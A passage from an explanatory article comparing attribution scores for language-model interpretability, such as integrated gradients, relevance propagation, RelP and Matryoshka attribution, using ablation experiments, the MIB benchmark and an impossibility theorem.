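| Integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| Relevance propagation | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Average activation | 93,828 | 89,751 | 139,874 | 65,900 | 188 million |
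| Weight size times activation | 359,248 | 347,227 | 360,083 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Weight size | 364,252 | 48,289 | 1.05 million | 7.38 million | 316,743 |
| Random | 548,318 | 101,662 | 762,286 | 7.19 million | 3.16 billion |

The attribution scores do far better than the others in all five models, and averaging their ranks gives the best result in four.

Even so, LLaMA-3.1-8B is barely usable after losing 30% of its rows, whether its perplexity is 830 or 762,286. Eswar and colleagues measured average accuracy on eight language tasks, where guessing scores about 0.3. The intact model scores 0.671. Without the lowest-ranked 30% of rows, it scores 0.392 with averaged ranks, 0.383 with integrated gradients and 0.292 with relevance propagation, which is no better than the 0.316 from removing random rows.

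The best score also depends on how much one removes. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest average activation leaves perplexity at 19.0 and accuracy at 0.692, exactly as in the intact model, so those rows apparently do nothing on these texts. Integrated gradients does worse at 10%, with a perplexity of 57 and an accuracy of 0.652. At 20% it does better, with a perplexity of 71 compared with about 39 trillion for average activation.

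### What the top of the ranking hides

A test that removed only the highest-ranked rows would have missed the failures of the simpler scores. The contrast between the two ends is already clear in LLaMA-3.1-8B after the removal of 5% of the rows:

| Score | Perplexity, lowest 5% removed | Perplexity, highest 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two ranks | 12.6 | 3,260,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 653,000 |
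| Relevance propagation | 71 | 611,000 |
| Average activation | 4,175 | 715,000 |
| Weight size times activation | 77,800 | 38,100 |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 21,800 |
| Random | 5,647 | 101 |

For every score, zeroing the highest-ranked 5% does much more damage than zeroing a random 5%. The same is true at 30% in this model. At the bottom of the ranking, average activation is hardly better than random choice. The two weight-size scores are much worse than random there, and zeroing their lowest 5% even does more damage than zeroing their highest 5%.

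The random scores show how noisy these figures are. Both entries in the table's last row are averages over three random draws, yet one is 56 times the other. A few of the model's rows probably matter so much that ablating any draw containing one of them breaks the model.

At 30% ablation, the top of the ranking is also less reliable in other models. Ablating the rows that relevance propagation ranks highest does less damage than ablating random rows in LLaMA-3.2-3B (perplexity of 126,000 versus 150,000) and in Gemma-3-12B (2.4 million versus 148 million). But at 5%, ablating the top-ranked rows raises Gemma's perplexity to about 600 trillion, compared with 44 for random rows. The ranking does find important rows, and the reversal at 30% comes from comparing models that are already broken.

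Perplexity can fall as more of a model is ablated. When the researchers zeroed Qwen3-8B's rows in order of their relevance propagation scores, highest first, perplexity was 1.3 billion with 5% of the rows zeroed but settled at about 151,000 once more than half were zeroed. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so by then the model was assigning nearly equal probability to every token.

### Stable rankings that fail the test

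Since ablation takes time, researchers often check a score by computing it on different samples of text and seeing whether the ranking changes. Eswar and colleagues tested this shortcut by computing each score on 8 passages and again on all 128. The second and third columns compare the two versions for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Score | Rank correlation | Overlap of the lowest 30% | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed |
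|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size times activation | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Average of the two ranks | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

The overlap is the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either. The two most stable rankings are by far the worst at finding dispensable rows, and the same is true in Qwen3-8B. Stability shows that a score is consistent, but not that it measures importance. For example, ranking rows by their position in the model file would be perfectly stable but no better at finding dispensable ones.

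Two of the scores improved as their rankings became more stable, so instability isn't a good sign. As the sample grew from 8 passages to 128, perplexity after removal fell from 1,092 to 830 with relevance propagation and from 123 to 98 with integrated gradients. With weight size times activation, it rose from 197,000 to 360,000. That score is stable because it depends largely on the weights, which are the same for every text, so more data can't correct it.

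Changing the corpus gave a similar result. When the researchers computed the scores on C4, a collection of web pages, the overlap with the Wikipedia-based set was 0.65 for relevance propagation and 0.99 for weight size times activation. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 732 with relevance propagation and 334,000 with weight size times activation.

### Relevance propagation and depth

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, relevance propagation gave a perplexity of 830, worse than the 459 from its layer-matched control, which uses random rows from the same layers. Integrated gradients did much better than its own control. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, with relevance propagation at 724 against 649 for its control, and integrated gradients at 229 against 3,239. Almost all of relevance propagation's advantage over completely random rows therefore comes from how many rows it takes from each layer.

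Another control suggests that relevance propagation places a few important rows at the very bottom of its ranking. Eswar and colleagues averaged its ranks with a shuffled copy of the ranks from integrated gradients, which amounts to adding noise. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, this lowered the perplexity from 830 to 119. Noise can help such a ranking because it moves some of the important rows out of the zeroed set. The early part of the curve fits this explanation, since zeroing the lowest 10% already gives a perplexity of 219, compared with 18 for integrated gradients.

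Eswar and colleagues also zeroed only the rows that both scores placed in their lowest 30%. Perplexity was 10.7 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 20.9 in Qwen3-8B, close to the intact values, so agreement between the two scores is a good sign that a row is dispensable. Zeroing the rows that only relevance propagation placed in its lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 28 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compare this with the perplexity of 66 for averaged ranks and conclude that rows on which the scores disagree carry a stronger signal. The comparison may not be fair, because those rows should make up only about 10% of the model, given how much the two sets overlap, and removing 10% by averaged ranks gives a perplexity of 16.

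### Why activation strength can look like a good score

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the poor result for average activation. The study ranked the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by several scores. Its own score is computed by taking the answer token's row in the unembedding matrix and propagating it backwards through a linear approximation of the model.

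They ran two tests. *Disruption* zeroes the highest-ranked units first, so a low figure is better. *Recovery* keeps only the highest-ranked units, so a high figure is better. The figures are areas under the whole curve, with the answer's original probability counted as 100:

| Ranking | Disruption, facts | Recovery, facts | Disruption, indirect objects | Recovery, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
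| Random | 19.77 | 27.55 | 21.85 | 27.54 |
| Neurons by activation strength | 0.37 | 27.58 | 0.87 | 27.53 |
| Heads by activation size | 0.66 | 93.43 | 0.15 | 93.07 |
| Size of contribution | 0.06 | 67.25 | 0.01 | 65.02 |
| Gradient alone | 0.28 | 27.62 | 0.00 | 30.95 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00 | 81.39 | 0.00 | 84.39 |
| Target propagation | 0.00 | 123.50 | 0.00 | 86.87 |

Ranking neurons by activation strength is almost as efficient as the best scores at destroying the prediction, but no better than a random order at recovering it. Recovery tests the bottom of the ranking, so this matches the result for weight rows, where average activation also did well at the top and badly at the bottom. Disruption values differ little between scores, with all of them below 1, whereas recovery values range from about 27.5 to 123.5.

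The studies agree on the pattern but measure slightly different things. A weight row can belong to any attention or MLP matrix, and some matrices may produce smaller outputs than others regardless of their importance. A single ranking by output size would then put many rows from those matrices at the bottom. MLP neurons are more alike, but the ranking by Jantsch and colleagues includes no attention heads. Neurons can't move information between tokens, so the missing heads may partly explain the ranking's poor recovery.

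Eswar and colleagues also use one ranking for all texts, while Jantsch and colleagues appear to rank units separately for each prompt. A unit that is very active on a few texts and inactive on the rest has a low average, so a single ranking may place it among the units to remove even though it matters for those few texts. Ranking units for each prompt avoids this error, but it can't identify a set of units that is safe to delete permanently.

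The number of units removed also matters. Yu and Ananiadou found that zeroing the ten most active neurons for each sentence did little or no harm. Ten neurons are about 0.003% of those in Llama-7B, while a disruption curve continues until every unit in the ranking has been removed. Large activations may therefore be a poor guide to the few neurons that promote an answer, even if they reliably identify a larger set that the model needs.

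Target propagation also agreed well with exact activation patching on the heads with a real effect, where the rank correlation was 0.905. The two methods' lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 70%. Across all 1,024 heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

### Eight scores for MLP neurons

Shilov and colleagues, who found the six neurons for the word after "an", compared eight scores by how well each one served their search. They built communities from each score's top five neurons per layer on a million prompts, then counted the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one community passed the three ablation tests:

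| Score | Prompts with a passing community |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient of the top token's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient of the actual next token's log probability | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient of the lead over the second token | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times length of the value vector | 2.74% |
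| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

The gradient clearly matters more than the activation, though multiplying the two helps. Because each score picks the same number of neurons per layer, the differences can't come from favouring the right layers. The tests require a community to be both necessary and sufficient, so a score that finds only disruptive neurons does badly.

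The activation scores did slightly worse than the shuffled communities, but this doesn't mean they are worse than chance, because the shuffled communities contain neurons that the gradient helped select. The researchers made them by taking successful communities found with the best score and exchanging their neurons within each layer.

On ordinary addition, the 40 neurons ranked highest by the best score included 17 of the 28 that other researchers had found in one layer by a different method. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that method had found. Forty random neurons from that layer would include fewer than one on average.

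### Integrated gradients against RelP

RelP, the score that freezes parts of the backward pass, does better than integrated gradients when the units are MLP neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two scores on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They computed the scores on 300 pairs of sentences, each with one singular subject and one plural subject, and tested the rankings on 40 new pairs.

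Their first measure, *faithfulness*, is how much of the logit difference remains when they keep the top neurons and set all the others to their averages. Their second, *completeness*, is how much remains when they ablate the top neurons instead. On both scales, 1 is the intact model's result and 0 is the result with every neuron ablated, so an ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

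With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to both ideals. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP also did at least as well as integrated gradients for most of the other kinds of unit tested.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the about 3.2 million counted this way in a seven-token sentence. But these neurons don't produce the verb on their own, because the attention heads still run and the ablated neurons keep their average outputs, which preserve whatever the sentences have in common.

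This may help explain why the methods rank differently here than they do for weight rows, where relevance propagation did worse than integrated gradients in three of the five models. Arora and colleagues multiply each gradient by the difference between two matched sentences. A neuron that responds equally to both gets a score of zero, and mean ablation largely preserves its contribution. Eswar and colleagues set whole rows to zero and measured the damage on general text, so giving a low score to a row that matters for all text leads to much more damage.

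### The MIB faithfulness curve

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 as a common test for such rankings. Its circuit track has 12 model-task pairs, and the tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and identifying indirect objects. The units are either nodes (attention heads and whole MLP layers) or edges (the connections between nodes).

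For each prompt there is a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. MIB keeps the top $k$ of $n$ units and gives the others their activations from the counterfactual prompt. If $L(k)$ is the resulting logit difference between the original answer and the counterfactual one, then

$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{L(k) - L(0)}{L(n) - L(0)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and −4 when every unit is patched. If keeping the top 1% of units gives a difference of 2, faithfulness at that point is (2 + 4)/8 = 0.75. If keeping the top 20% gives 12, it is (12 + 4)/8 = 2. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some units reduce the right answer's lead, and patching them raises that lead above its value in the intact model.

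The main score, called CPR, is the area under this curve from 0.1% to 100% of the units. Sets that reproduced the model perfectly at every size would score about 1. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the units, and about a tenth lies below 10%, so CPR is a weak test of whether a ranking identifies a small circuit.

### Learning the order by ablation

The method at the top of the MIB leaderboard doesn't calculate its scores from a formula. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn an order by repeatedly ablating the model during training. Every unit starts with a score $s_i$ of zero, and each training step does the following:

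1. Pick a random number $k$ of units to keep.
2. Give each unit a weight between 0 and 1, $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function and $c$ is chosen so that the weights add up to $k$.
3. Mix each unit's own activation, in proportion $\alpha_i$, with its activation on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve it.

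For example, if the scores are 2, 0 and −2 and $k = 1.5$, then $c$ is 0 and the weights are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. A larger $k$ raises all three weights but never changes their order, so each set of top units contains every smaller set. In testing, each unit is either kept or fully patched.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. With plain gradient descent, the first step gives each unit, on average, its integrated gradient weighted towards the middle of the path, minus the average over all units. Later steps can correct these scores because the model then runs with many units partly patched, which reveals some of the interactions that scoring units one at a time misses.

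On MIB's secret test set, the edge version scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The edge version beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. On the public test set, the method did significantly better than every baseline the researchers tuned themselves, for both nodes and edges.

Perfect reproduction would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the kept units push the logit difference much further than the whole model does, not that its circuits are almost three times as accurate. The training rewards this because it maximises the same logit difference. The recovery figure of 123.5 for target propagation has a similar explanation.

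The Matryoshka paper acknowledges that CPR has no upper limit and gives higher scores to large circuits. It therefore adds a measure called compactness, which counts how often the original answer still scores higher than the counterfactual one and gives more weight to small sets. On this measure, the paper's method is better than integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly worse for others. Picking small values of $k$ more often during training puts the method ahead on compactness but lowers its CPR somewhat.

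### Is training on the test circular?

A score trained on ablations will tend to do well when tested by ablation. Sajjad and colleagues' advice to evaluate a ranking by a different method applies here, because training and testing use the same counterfactual patching and logit difference.

The results on the secret test set partly answer the objection, since they show that the order works on examples not used in training. Training on ablations also doesn't guarantee success. Two older methods that learn masks this way did worse, even when they were trained separately for many circuit sizes, which took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution.

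Transfer between tasks is somewhat stronger evidence, because an order that exploited quirks of one dataset would be unlikely to work on another. An order learned on one task often worked on a related one, and transfer tended to be better when the scores for the two tasks agreed more closely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same two attention heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, ranked highly for subtraction, addition and questions about months. But the transfer tests still use the same kind of patching, and in Dhawan's fly model, a score matched to one replacement value could do badly with another.

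The circularity matters less when the goal is to keep the fewest units that preserve a behaviour, because it makes sense to optimise for that directly. It is more of a problem for the claim that removing the top units would do the most damage. In the toy model $y = 3a + b + \max(c, d)$, the best order for keeping units is $a, c, b, d$, which gives outputs of 3, 5 and 6 after one, two and three units, but the most damaging pair to remove is $a$ and $b$. MIB only tests keeping the top units, so a method can do very well on it without finding the most damaging set.

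### An impossibility theorem

In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that using some attribution scores to infer how a model responds to local changes can be no better than random guessing. *Matryoshka Attribution* describes the theorem as covering any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients has both properties.

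An example with a single unit shows the difficulty. Suppose the unit's activation $h$ is 2, the baseline is 0, and the output is either $h$ or $3h - h^2$. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at $h = 2$, so integrated gradients gives the unit a score of 2 in both cases. But a slight increase in $h$ would raise the first output and lower the second.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to their method. It learns only a ranking, and adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so its scores are neither complete nor linear. It also optimises directly for the task the user cares about, which they say is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the method works. The evidence for that is its results on MIB and related tasks.

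The theorem is also weaker evidence than it may seem that integrated gradients predicts ablation damage poorly. In the example, setting $h$ to zero lowers both outputs by 2, exactly as the score predicts, because ablation moves the unit all the way to the baseline. The scores can still be wrong when several units interact. But the theorem shows only that such methods can fail, and integrated gradients did far better than random choice at finding dispensable weight rows.
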